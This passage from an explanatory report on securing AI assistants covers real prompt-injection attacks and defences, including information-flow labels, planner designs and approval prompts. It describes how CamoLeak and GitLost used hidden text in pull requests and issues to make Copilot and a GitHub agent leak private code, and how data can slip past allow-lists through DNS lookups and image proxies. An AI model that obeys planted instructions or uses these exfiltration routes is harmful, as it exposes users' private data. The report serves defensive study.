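A third attack, CamoLeak, affected Copilot Chat, an assistant for programmers on GitHub. An attacker hid instructions in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. When a developer asked Copilot about the pull request, it had the developer's permissions, so it could search private repositories for passwords or source code. Dataconomy's *Attackers used AI prompts to silently exfiltrate code from GitHub repositories* (2025) explains that GitHub normally prevents its pages from sending data directly to outside sites. But GitHub allows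 images fetched through its own service, Camo, which the attack used to get the data out.

GitHub responded in August 2025 by turning off images in Copilot Chat, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories*. This was more thorough than adding another rule about image addresses, because it closed the whole route. Losing pictures in the assistant's answers is a minor loss for programmers, and Dana would hardly miss them when she asks about a delivery.

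Many systems instead keep an allow-list of sites to which an assistant may send requests. The list works only if nobody untrustworthy can observe what reaches those sites. Camo and the trusted Microsoft services in the attacks on Copilot fetched images from elsewhere. A public forum shows its visitors whatever the assistant posts there. Trail of Bits got data past such lists by having assistants look up made-up addresses under an approved site's name, since other people on the network can see unencrypted lookups. It also used search queries with rare terms, which outsiders could monitor through Google's statistics for website owners.

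Chrome's rule is stronger than a list of allowed sites because it applies to the whole address. The model can choose a known page but can't add Dana's data to the address. Its choice of page can still leak some information, but sending a long document this way would take a conspicuous number of visits.

### Private code in a public comment

GitHub keeps public and private repositories on the same website, so a company that wants to separate them has to set limits by repository. In 2026 GitHub introduced Agentic Workflows, which lets a team write instructions in ordinary language for an agent to follow whenever something happens in a repository. The agent could, for instance, answer new issues, which are bug reports and requests that outsiders can post on a public project. It runs on Anthropic's Claude or GitHub Copilot, and nobody has to approve its work first.

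GitHub expected attacks on this feature. Its *Under the hood* (March 2026) assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and will misuse legitimate channels. The design therefore keeps secrets away from the agent, checks its proposed changes before they take effect, and logs everything.

In July, researchers at Noma Security got private text out through an ordinary public comment, in an attack they called GitLost. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) describes the workflow they tested. When somebody assigned an issue, the workflow read its title and text and posted a comment in reply. It could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

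The researchers opened an issue on a public repository, written as a routine request from a sales executive, with instructions for the agent in the text. They needed no programming and no access to the organisation. After GitHub's automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README file, a project's introductory page, from one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment. A small change in the wording of the request got past GitHub's safeguards against this.

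The demonstration exposed one introductory page in a test, so it doesn't show how much private code real organisations have lost. The workflow also had more access than the default. According to GitHub's documentation, an agent can normally read the current repository and public ones, but an owner has to set up extra authentication for other private repositories. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) therefore calls the workflow misconfigured.

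That description is fair, but the mistake is easy to make. An owner might connect private repositories to improve the agent's answers without considering that strangers will write some of its questions and read all of its replies. The participant rule would have prevented this. Everyone can read a public comment, so the agent should draw only on material that everyone may read, which excludes private repositories.

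The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that the flaw has no code fix and that Noma proposed a warning in GitHub's documentation, which GitHub had not added. No patch can guarantee that a model will ignore a stranger's instructions, but ordinary software can block the model from reading private files when its answer will be public. That would have stopped GitLost regardless of what was written in the issue. Noma also recommends giving agents the fewest permissions they need and restricting what they can post publicly.

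GitHub has software of this kind, a gateway between the agent and its tools. According to the gateway's description, *gh-aw-mcpg*, an owner can limit which repositories an agent reads and control where it writes. This division between reading and writing resembles Chrome's two sets, but applies to repositories instead of websites.

The gateway can also remove text from people the organisation doesn't trust. According to GitHub's documentation, a workflow on a public repository by default receives issues and comments only from the owner, members, collaborators and a few other trusted sources. The gateway would remove an outsider's issue before it reached the model. Neither SiliconANGLE nor The Next Web mentions this filter in connection with GitLost. Noma's test may have taken place before GitHub made the filter the default, or the workflow may have used a lower setting.

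A lower setting is sometimes necessary. An agent that sorts bug reports from the public has to read them, much as Dana's assistant has to read the supplier's email. A maintainer can read individual issues and label them to let them through, but on a busy project that would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

For those workflows, the limit on private material matters more. On 12 July, five days after Noma's disclosure, GitHub merged a change to the feature's code, GitHub's *feat* (2026), that lets an owner allow private data to reach public places by declaring this in the workflow's settings. The declaration turns off the gateway's protections against that transfer. The strict security mode accepts exemptions only for named tool servers. The change doesn't mention GitLost or establish whether the protections were already working when Noma ran its test. But requiring an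 explicit exemption is a sensible default, because an owner can no longer permit the transfer merely by connecting a private repository.

The same pattern had appeared in May 2025, before Agentic Workflows existed, when a public issue led an assistant to its user's private repositories. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) recommends treating an automated workflow that handles untrusted GitHub content as high-risk if it can also read secrets or files or communicate externally. Microsoft's researchers had seen injection attempts in public repositories that used several vendors' assistants, including instructions in comments that browsers don't display.

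An organisation can avoid the combination by splitting the work between two agents. One would read public issues and public repositories and reply in public. The other would read private repositories and write only where employees can see the result. If the public agent passed on a stranger's issue, instructions hidden in it might mislead the private agent, but the private agent could not publish what it found. When an answer depended on private code, an employee would have to write the public reply.

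## Permissions that change with what the assistant has read

Splitting GitHub work between a public agent and a private one follows a more general rule. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, advises users never to let one assistant combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft.

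As soon as Dana's assistant opens the supplier's email, it has the whole combination: access to her private mailbox, text written by the supplier, and the ability to reply. Blocking every way to send data out is hard, because even an image or a link can carry data. Willison notes that vendors usually fixed the attacks reported against their products by closing the route the data took. They can't do this for people who connect tools from several makers themselves.

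Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a rule for designers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an assistant should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the assistant's actions, or the designers need another reliable check. Meta modelled the rule partly on a 2019 guideline from the programmers of Chromium, the open-source basis of Chrome. The guideline, which Willison quotes in *Chromium Docs* (2025), is that code should not combine untrustworthy input, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

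Meta's rule covers more than data theft, because an injected instruction can also make an assistant delete files or cancel meetings. Willison welcomed the broader scope in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), since the trifecta covers only data theft.

The rule is too strict for Dana's errand. Meta describes three safe versions of an email assistant. One reads mail only from trustworthy senders, another has no access to private data, and the third sends only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Dana's assistant has to read a stranger's message, look at her calendar and write back to the same stranger, so she would have to approve a one-line reply. The rule also doesn't distinguish a free hour on Thursday from the salary folder, since both are private.

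In other cases the rule is too loose. It permits an assistant to read untrusted text and make changes as long as it has no access to anything sensitive. Willison later added to his post that this combination can still cause harm. For example, a stranger's instruction might make such an assistant publish a false delivery notice on the company's website. A designer could avoid this by classifying the website as sensitive, but then the result depends on how the designer classifies each system. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't protect against excessive privileges or an assistant's own mistakes.

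Meta also lets an assistant change its properties during a session. For example, it might browse the web without access to private data, then permanently give up outside communication before opening the company's internal systems. What it may do next depends on what it has already read. Information-flow control applies the same idea to individual pieces of data.

### Labels for trust and readership

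Information-flow control attaches labels to data, and software outside the model checks the labels before the data or its influence moves on. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, depending on whether a possible attacker could have written it. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read it. Dana's data might have these labels:

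| Data | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| Supplier's email | Untrusted | Dana, supplier |
| Warehouse schedule | Trusted | Dana, Priya |
| Dana's calendar | Trusted | Dana |

Costa and colleagues treat the user's request as trusted and public unless somebody labels it otherwise. When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔. This is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both:

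integrity(x ⊔ y) = trusted if x and y are both trusted, otherwise untrusted

readers(x ⊔ y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

A note based on the supplier's email and the warehouse schedule is therefore untrusted, and only Dana may read it, because she is the only person on both lists. The participant rule uses the same intersection, but the application must know the recipients before it retrieves anything. With labels, the assistant can read first, and the software checks the recipients when the assistant tries to send.

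Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's context it used to write a sentence, so the basic method labels everything the model writes with the join of all the labels in its context. A copied sentence, a paraphrase, and a confidential figure disguised as an innocent detail all get the same label.

Before each tool call, the software can make two checks. The integrity check applies to consequential calls, such as sending a message or paying a bill:

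allow the call only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted

The confidentiality check applies to calls that send data a to a group of recipients R:

allow the call only if R ⊆ readers(a)

The confidentiality check alone would limit where the data could go, but it would not stop a stranger from directing the assistant. The integrity check alone would let Dana send her private data to anyone. Costa and colleagues consider that reasonable because a release in a trusted context is probably intentional.

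### Dana's errand with FIDES

The planner that Costa and colleagues built is called FIDES. A planner is the part of an assistant that passes messages to the model and decides what to do with its tool calls. An ordinary planner puts each tool result into the model's context, so the context's label becomes stricter with everything the assistant reads. FIDES tries to keep the context's label unchanged:

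| After this step | Context label, ordinary planner | Context label, FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's request | Trusted, anyone | Trusted, anyone |
| Supplier's email | Untrusted, Dana and supplier | Trusted, anyone |
| Thursday's calendar | Untrusted, Dana only | Trusted, anyone |
| Yes-or-no answer | Not used | Untrusted, Dana only, yes or no |
| **Call to send the reply** | **Refused** | **Allowed if the policy accepts a yes or no** |

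With the ordinary planner, the call to send the reply fails both checks. It fails the first because sending is consequential and the context contains a stranger's text. It fails the second because the context also contains calendar entries that only Dana may read, and the reply would go to the supplier. The refusal would be right if a hidden instruction had led the model to put Dana's appointments in the reply. But the software would also refuse to send "Thursday is fine", so the assistant could never answer an email from outside the company.

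FIDES compares the label of each tool result with the label of the context. If the result's label is stricter, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It can do this for each field separately, hiding the body of an email but leaving a verified date visible. The model can pass a variable to another tool without seeing its contents.

Some tasks require a model to read the hidden text. FIDES gives that work to an isolated model with no tools, which puts its answer in another variable. The planner can require a fixed form of answer, such as a yes or no or a choice from a short list. It can then inspect the answer, which brings it into the context along with its label. For Dana's errand, the calls might be:

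```
#mail     = read thread 8812
#calendar = read calendar for 15 October
#free     = ask the isolated model: "Is Dana free at the proposed time?"
            using #mail and #calendar, answer yes or no
inspect #free
send mail to orders@supplier.example: "Thursday is fine."
```

The yes or no is untrusted because the supplier's email helped produce it, and only Dana may read it because it also draws on her calendar. Strict checks would still block the reply. FIDES therefore records the form of an answer in its label, so a policy can make an exception for data that carries only one bit. Dana's company could allow a yes or no about her availability to affect a reply and reach the supplier.

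An instruction hidden in the email could still change the isolated model's answer from yes to no. It could also make the answer depend on whether Dana has a doctor's appointment that day, which would reveal one private fact. But it couldn't make the planner open the salary folder, add an attachment or write to somebody else, because the planner never sees the instruction.

### CaMeL and the dual-model pattern

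The idea of keeping hostile text away from the planning model is older than FIDES. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recalls proposing a dual-model pattern in April 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. The privileged model refers to the quarantined model's results by name without ever reading them, for example when displaying an email summary.

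Researchers at Google DeepMind found a weakness in this pattern. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and if somebody has planted an instruction in the notes, it may return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model's plan would still be what the user wanted, but the document would go to the wrong person.

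Their system, CaMeL, also tracks where each value came from. The privileged model translates the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. A special interpreter then runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. The designers call these tags capabilities, although they don't grant access to an object as Hardy's capabilities do.

The tags determine which calls a policy allows. An email policy might allow a message only if the recipient's address is trusted. In the example with Bob, the address came from the notes, so the interpreter would prompt the user before sending the message. In Dana's errand, the address comes from her contacts, so the reply would go out without a prompt.

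CaMeL also improves privacy, because the company that runs the privileged model sees only the user's request, not her mail or files. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a smaller model on the user's own computer might be able to do it.

FIDES calls its planning model again after each tool result, so the model can respond to the result, such as a yes or no about Thursday. CaMeL's program has to allow for the possible results in advance. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, point out that CaMeL's separate policies for each tool can express conditions that a simple comparison of labels cannot. But CaMeL's guarantees depend on each of those policies being correct and complete.

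According to Willison, the CaMeL paper claims that the design "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark, but says that prompt injection is not fully solved. Users have to write and maintain the policies, and they may start approving everything if the system asks too often.

### How much work the checks prevent

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. For each attack, they placed instructions in data the assistant would read, and assumed the attacker knew which tools the assistant had. They ran everything five times, mostly with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

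Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES. A simpler defence, which asks the model at the start to remove the tools it won't need, allowed 20. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against any planner. Three still counted as successes against FIDES under AgentDojo's scoring, but Costa and colleagues reviewed the results by hand and excluded some kinds of cases, such as calls that a check had already blocked. They also excluded attacks that changed only the wording of a text, which could still mislead Dana if the text was a summary she relied on.

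Averaged equally over AgentDojo's four settings, the ordinary planner completed about 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed about 61% and 50%. Hiding text lowered completion without checks because GPT-4o often confused variable names or failed to query the isolated model. But it also meant that adding the checks reduced completion by only about 11 percentage points, compared with 42 for the ordinary planner.

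A better model reduced the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES without checks completed only 6.3 percentage points fewer tasks than the ordinary planner. With checks, it completed 16 points more. Today's models are much stronger than o1 and would probably make fewer mistakes with variables, but the policy itself would still cause refusals.

These tests did not include the fixed answer forms that Dana's errand needs, because most AgentDojo tasks do not require them. FIDES also hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential. The published results therefore provide little evidence of how well the yes-or-no method works in practice.

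Costa and colleagues say that questions to the isolated model add delay and use more text, but they give no figures for time or money. They also say they had not optimised the design. FIDES asks questions and makes tool calls one at a time, so it could be improved.

Results based on a fixed set of attacks may also overstate how well a defence works. Willison's *New prompt injection papers* describes a study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, who attacked 12 published defences and adjusted their attacks until they worked. They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although almost no attacks had succeeded in the original tests of most of them. A label check should resist such adjusted attacks better than a detector, because it doesn't read the text. An attacker would have to look for mislabelled data or a tool with a carelessly written policy,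 which AgentDojo's attacks don't do.

### Assistants that remember earlier requests

An assistant may store what it has read and use it days later. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks the assistant on Monday for an invoice from a company called Acme and tells it to remember the details. An attacker has put his own account number in the invoice. On Tuesday, the user tells the assistant to pay the invoice they discussed yesterday. If the assistant saved the account number without a label, it has no record that the number came from a stranger's text.

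Their system, SPA, stores each result with its label and a short description. In the Tuesday example, the planner sees the description but not the account number or any instructions in the invoice. It writes a complete plan in a small language with six kinds of step. The software works out every label in the plan and checks them all before any tool runs, so a forbidden last step can't leave the task half finished. Here the payment would fail the check because the account number is still untrusted.

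A genuine invoice from Acme would fail for the same reason, which helps explain SPA's results. Girrens and Wang tested SPA on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, using 949 combinations of tasks and attacks. They also split the 97 user tasks into series of two to five requests, so that later requests depended on stored results.

| System and test | Tasks completed without label checks | Tasks completed with label checks | Successful attacks with label checks |
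|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, GPT-4o | 84% | 42% | 0 |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 61% | 50% | 0 |
| SPA, single requests, GPT-5.4 nano | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0% |
| SPA, series of requests, GPT-5.4 nano | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The rows for SPA and FIDES cannot be compared directly because the tests used different models, labels and policies, and averaged their results differently. In SPA's results, the label checks appear to add little protection. Without them, only four of the 949 attacks on single requests succeeded, all in the same banking task. The checks stopped those four but reduced the share of completed tasks by 24 percentage points.

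The plan explains most of these results, because AgentDojo's attacks are mainly instructions, and a planner that writes its whole plan before reading anything can't follow them. The labels are meant to guard against false values, such as the attacker's account number, which can do damage even when the plan is sound. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used only weakly tests delayed attacks through memory. The 0.2% in the last row seems to be a scoring error, since SPA had rejected the plans in question.

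Hiding stored data from the planner reduced performance only slightly by comparison. When an earlier request had saved the result that a later one needed, SPA retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. With the checks off, also showing the planner the stored values raised completion from 62.5% to 65.9% and successful attacks from 0.3% to 0.6%.

SPA can also hide the descriptions of installed tools from the planner, whereas FIDES treats those descriptions as trustworthy. The planner then describes the tools it needs, and the software looks for installed ones that match. This protects against a hostile description, but about three-quarters of the runs failed because the software found no match, and only 14.1% of single-request tasks succeeded even without label checks. For now, a company would do better to review each tool's description before installing the tool.

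### Policies written as types

A programming language can do some of this checking. Many languages give every value a type, such as a number or a date, and reject a program that uses a value of the wrong type. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) have the model write its actions as a program in Haskell, a language whose types also show what effects a program can have. A program with a purely numerical type, for example, can't send mail or open a file.

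The main example is an assistant that compiles a bibliography using only entries from a trusted database of papers. Trusted entries have their own type, and only the database's function can create values of that type. The function that writes to the bibliography accepts nothing else. The model can sort and select entries freely, but a program that adds an invented entry fails type checking and never runs.

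Dana's company could define an address type that only a lookup in her contacts can produce, and a sending function that accepts only that type. If the model wrote a program that sent a message to an address taken from the supplier's email, the type checker would reject it.

This system returns the error to the model and lets it try again. SPA instead stops after one failure, because its designers worry that repeated attempts could eventually turn an unsafe plan into one that passes. Retrying is safe if the policy is correct, since every attempt has to satisfy it, but if the policy is flawed, retries would give the model more chances to find a gap in it.

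A program can also read something and then start a new model call that uses the result, which makes the approach more flexible than a plan fixed at the start. The new call may read hostile text, so an attacker could influence what it tries to do, but it runs under the same policy as the program that started it, or a stricter one.

Zhou and colleagues also used an existing Haskell library for information-flow control, and report that the assistant completed more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL across several models and attacks. The approach requires more work from the programmer, because the guarantee covers the whole application only if all of it is written in the typed language. Most office assistants are not written in it, so companies are more likely to adopt the approach for new products than for the ones they already use.

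### When everything becomes restricted

Joining labels can make them stricter but never looser, so a long conversation tends towards the strictest possible label. Suppose that by eleven o'clock Dana's assistant has read a carrier's notice, the warehouse schedule and her calendar in one context. The context is now untrusted, and only Dana may read what the assistant writes. For the rest of the day, the assistant can answer her questions, but it can't send a message or change a booking.

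Starting a new context for each task prevents this, but the assistant forgets what it has learned. Using variables, labeling each field separately, and reading less also help. In one of the Slack tests, GPT-4o asked for a list of channels although the user had already named the channel, and the list made the context untrusted. Costa and colleagues suggest telling the planner about labels and policies so that it can avoid such steps.

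Another method looks for the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. If the carrier's notice had nothing to do with Dana's question, the new answer would not have the notice's label. Costa and colleagues mention this work but did not use it in FIDES.

Some data has to be relabeled deliberately. The personnel office might release an average salary, or a program might compare the account number on Acme's invoice with the one in the company's records and mark the invoice's number as trusted if they match. An injection detector could also raise a document's label, but then the guarantee would be only as reliable as the detector. Costa and colleagues warn against weakening the system this way.

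### Tasks that follow instructions in documents

Users often want an assistant to follow instructions in a document. Costa and colleagues give the example of a request to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, where the list determines which tools the assistant needs. They classified 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as depending on data in this way, but only 5% of the office tasks. In many of the banking tasks, the user asks the assistant to read a file and carry out its instructions, and FIDES blocks most of these by design.

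If Dana is the only person who can write to her to-do list, the company can label it trusted. Costa and colleagues describe a version of the integrity label that lists a document's possible writers. When data is combined, the new label includes everyone on the original lists. A policy could then accept instructions from Dana and Priya but not from anything the supplier helped to write.

For a stranger's document, the planner can give the isolated model a short list of categories. The model might classify an email as a meeting request, an out-of-office reply or a forwarded message, and the planner would take the matching step. The sender could then choose among these steps but not add new ones. This works for routine requests, though Dana would still have to decide how to handle a supplier's unusual but reasonable request.

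The checks can also permit a bad decision. In one banking task, the assistant had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the untrusted description of each transaction but left the amounts and dates visible. The model classified a large payment as suspicious from its size alone and changed the password. The rules allowed the change because the model had read nothing untrusted, but it had also acted without reading the descriptions, which were the most useful evidence.

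### Influence without copied text

An assistant can reveal private information through its actions, even if it sends no private data. Suppose it checks Dana's calendar for Thursday and opens the supplier's public timetable only if she is free. The timetable's address was already public, so it passes the confidentiality check. But the supplier's server records the visit, and the supplier could learn from that record that Dana is free on Thursday.

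Somebody may be able to infer secret data from which steps an assistant takes. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow, and FIDES doesn't prevent it. Costa and colleagues prove a weaker property called explicit secrecy. Roughly, this means that if the assistant takes a given series of steps, the public results of those steps don't depend on the secret data. Preventing implicit flows completely would mean allowing almost no outside calls after the assistant had read anything confidential.

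SPA goes further by giving any step that runs only under some condition the label of the data in that condition. In the example, opening the timetable would get the calendar's label, and the check would refuse it. This works because SPA's plans state their conditions explicitly, while a model's reasons for choosing a tool are hidden in its calculations. The rule also makes more plans fail.

Neither design covers every way information can leak. Costa and colleagues exclude timing and the size of network messages, and SPA excludes similar leaks below the level of its software. These leaks hardly matter for Dana's delivery, but a bank or a government department might care about them more.

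### Who assigns the first labels

All of these systems rely on data arriving with the right label. Some labels can come from existing records. An email's sender and recipients are probably entitled to read it, although somebody may have shared it more widely. Mail servers can often verify the sender's address, so the system can trust that field even when it can't trust the body. A file's access list can show who is allowed to read it, but if the file was shared too widely, the label will also allow too many readers.

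Integrity is harder to record. If Priya pasted part of the supplier's email into the warehouse schedule, the file service would list her as the author, and an assistant would treat the supplier's words as trusted. To prevent this, the label would have to stay with the text when she pastes it, which ordinary office software doesn't do.

In their tests, Costa and colleagues avoided the problem by marking a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. This gives a clear measure of the planner, but a real company doesn't know in advance where attackers will write. The zero successful attacks therefore show that the checks work when the labels are right, but the tests didn't measure how often a company would label fields correctly.

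The tools need labels as well, so somebody has to decide that sending mail is consequential and that searching the web sends data out. Girrens and Wang list these settings among the things an operator must simply trust, and note that a wrong setting can block safe work or allow an attack. A cautious default would treat unlabelled text as untrusted and a new tool as consequential, which would cause many refusals in the first weeks.

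### What the checks guarantee

If the labels and policies are correct and every tool call is checked, then under the strict policy untrusted text can't choose a consequential action or supply its arguments, and the assistant can't pass data to a recipient who isn't allowed to read it. These protections hold however well the attacker writes and however easily the model is fooled, a guarantee that no detector or training method offers.

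Each exception narrows the guarantee. If a policy allows the body of a message to be untrusted, a stranger can't choose the recipient but can influence what the message says. If it accepts an untrusted yes-or-no answer, the stranger can influence only that answer.

An application that loads images automatically should check the assistant's answers to the user as well as its tool calls, because EchoLeak got data out through an image in Copilot's answer. Costa and colleagues treat answers as harmless in their examples and check only tool calls, but FIDES can also check answers, because the software can apply a policy to anything the planner produces.

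The checks also don't make an answer true. If the supplier falsely writes that Dana's purchasing manager has already agreed to Thursday, the isolated model may repeat the claim in its summary, and every label will still be correct. A hidden instruction could also make the model leave out a price increase or return an empty summary. The software can warn Dana that the summary depends on untrusted text, which would at least give her a reason to open the original email before relying on the summary.

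## Asking the user to approve actions

Several of the designs described so far, including CaMeL, PAuth and MiniScope, fall back on asking the user for approval. Approval gives the assistant new authority, so it must be as precise as any other grant of permission.

### What a valid approval contains

Suppose Dana's assistant has drafted a reply to a supplier. The application could ask her, "Allow the assistant to use your email?", or it could show her the finished message and the supplier's address and ask whether to send it. If she says yes to the first question, an instruction hidden in an email she receives next month could make the assistant send anything to anyone. Saying yes to the second approves only one message, which she has seen.

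In Biometric Update, Vuppala describes a fictional employee, Emily, who asks her company's assistant for access to a dashboard. Once she confirms, the software records the assistant, her account, the dashboard and the one action the assistant may take, a single request for viewing access. This authority expires if the assistant doesn't use it. The system that receives the request checks it against the record and accepts a matching request only once. If the connection drops and the assistant tries again, it gets the original tracking number instead of creating a second request. A different dashboard requires a new confirmation.

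An approval for Dana's reply could follow the same pattern:

```
who      assistant-17, for Dana
action   send one message
target   orders@supplier.example, in thread 8812
data     the text shown to Dana, no attachments
expiry   after sending, or at 15:00
proof    Dana's passkey, 14:32
```

The data line is easy to forget, but if the record contained only the recipient, the assistant could show Dana one text and send another. The application can prevent this by storing a short code calculated from the approved text and refusing to send a message with a different code. If the mail service supports Rich Authorization Requests, they could carry most of the other lines.

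An assistant that can click buttons may be able to click "approve" itself, so proof that the user approved an action matters. Vuppala considers a signed-in session sufficient for routine requests. For riskier ones, he wants proof the assistant can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey (a sign-in key stored on the user's device) or a biometric check that a live person is present. He would also record what the user saw when approving.

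The approver must have the authority she passes on. In Vuppala's design, the software checks just before opening access that the approver still has authority over the dashboard.

### What people agree to share

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied how people decide whether to let an AI assistant share their data. They recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research panel, and removed two for invalid responses. Participants imagined that they were training a personal assistant of the future. They answered 20 questions about whether it could share their data with tools such as a travel-booking service, choosing each time to always share, share once, refuse once or always refuse. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need.

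The researchers asked participants about privacy beforehand and warned them in every permission question that the assistant might collect too much data. Even so, 95.1% chose "always share" at least once. The paper also reports 82.8% when all the data was necessary and 74.4% when some was not, so the 95.1% figure probably counts both kinds of question.

Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission*, which covered the study in December 2025, reported that about 90% of participants shared unneeded information in at least some scenarios. In the paper itself, only 3.0% of participants never did so, which puts the figure at 97%. The 90% refers to those who over-shared in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw.

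Participants also withheld data that a task required, and only 8.9% never did so. They were careful with data that sounds sensitive, withholding Social Security numbers in 46.3% of cases, but over-shared the name of a workspace in 88.9%. They shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they believed it was necessary, and still did so in more than a third of cases when they recognised that it was unneeded.

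No real data was at risk, so people might be more careful in practice, although they would also get fewer warnings. Wu and colleagues then built a model that predicted participants' decisions with 85.1% accuracy. It could spare Dana many questions, but because it predicts her choices, it would also repeat her habit of sharing too much.

### Approving actions outside the task

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions were part of the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

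One group of participants approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The remaining participants set their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Result | Person reviews every action | Model screens first | User's own rules |
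|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Extra actions approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All extra actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The screening model referred all seven extra actions to the participants, who approved nearly half of them, so better detection alone would not have helped.

Approving an extra action isn't always a mistake, because a user may decide she wants it. Most people in every group approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third of those who reviewed every action also let the assistant read private messages, which no task required.

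People who wrote their own rules blocked the least, mainly because they seldom decided anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the extra actions that came up. Yan recruited some of this group later and without random assignment, so the difference between groups is less certain than the results within this group.

### Approval fatigue

Coding assistants often ask users for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97% and says that developers may face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Most commands are probably safe, so even someone who read every prompt carefully would approve most of them. The approval rates therefore don't show how many users read the prompts.

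In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners about permissions. Of the 107 who answered, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to test people's attention. The testers worked on coding tasks in a practice environment, and at one point the software replaced the text of a routine prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

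The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was comparing people with its own automated approver. But even if developers noticed three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands.

Many users respond to frequent prompts by turning them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them, and that 31 involved prompts that didn't tell the user enough. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains.

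People can turn off approval prompts and still supervise the assistant. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often, but also interrupted the assistant more often. They seem to watch the work as a whole instead of checking each step.

### Asking too often or too seldom

Too many questions train people to click without reading, and too few let consequential actions through without review. If s is the share of harmful actions that trigger a question, and c is the share of those questions that the user answers with a refusal:

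harmful actions stopped = s × c

An application that asks the user to approve every action covers all the harmful ones, but the user might catch only 5% of them, as happened late in the testers' sessions. With an application that asks rarely, the user might keep catching 17% of the harmful actions it asks about, which was the rate early in the sessions. That application would stop more harmful actions overall as long as it asked about more than 5/17, or about 29%, of them. These rates may not apply to office work, but the same trade-off does, because every question about a harmless action makes the user less likely to read the next one.

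A rate of 17% is still poor, so the questions themselves need to improve. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that a prompt without context leaves the user guessing, while an "always allow" button expands what the user trusts without making this obvious. An application can instead ask the user to approve a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject a plan because it is poor rather than unsafe, but either way they have to read it first.

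Chrome's assistant asks for approval only before certain actions. It checks sites against a fixed list and requires confirmation before opening sensitive ones, such as those for banking or personal medical information. It also asks before Chrome signs in to a site with Google Password Manager, whose stored passwords the model can't read directly. Parker says the assistant will also try to pause before completing a purchase, making a payment or sending a message, and then either ask permission or have the user complete the step.

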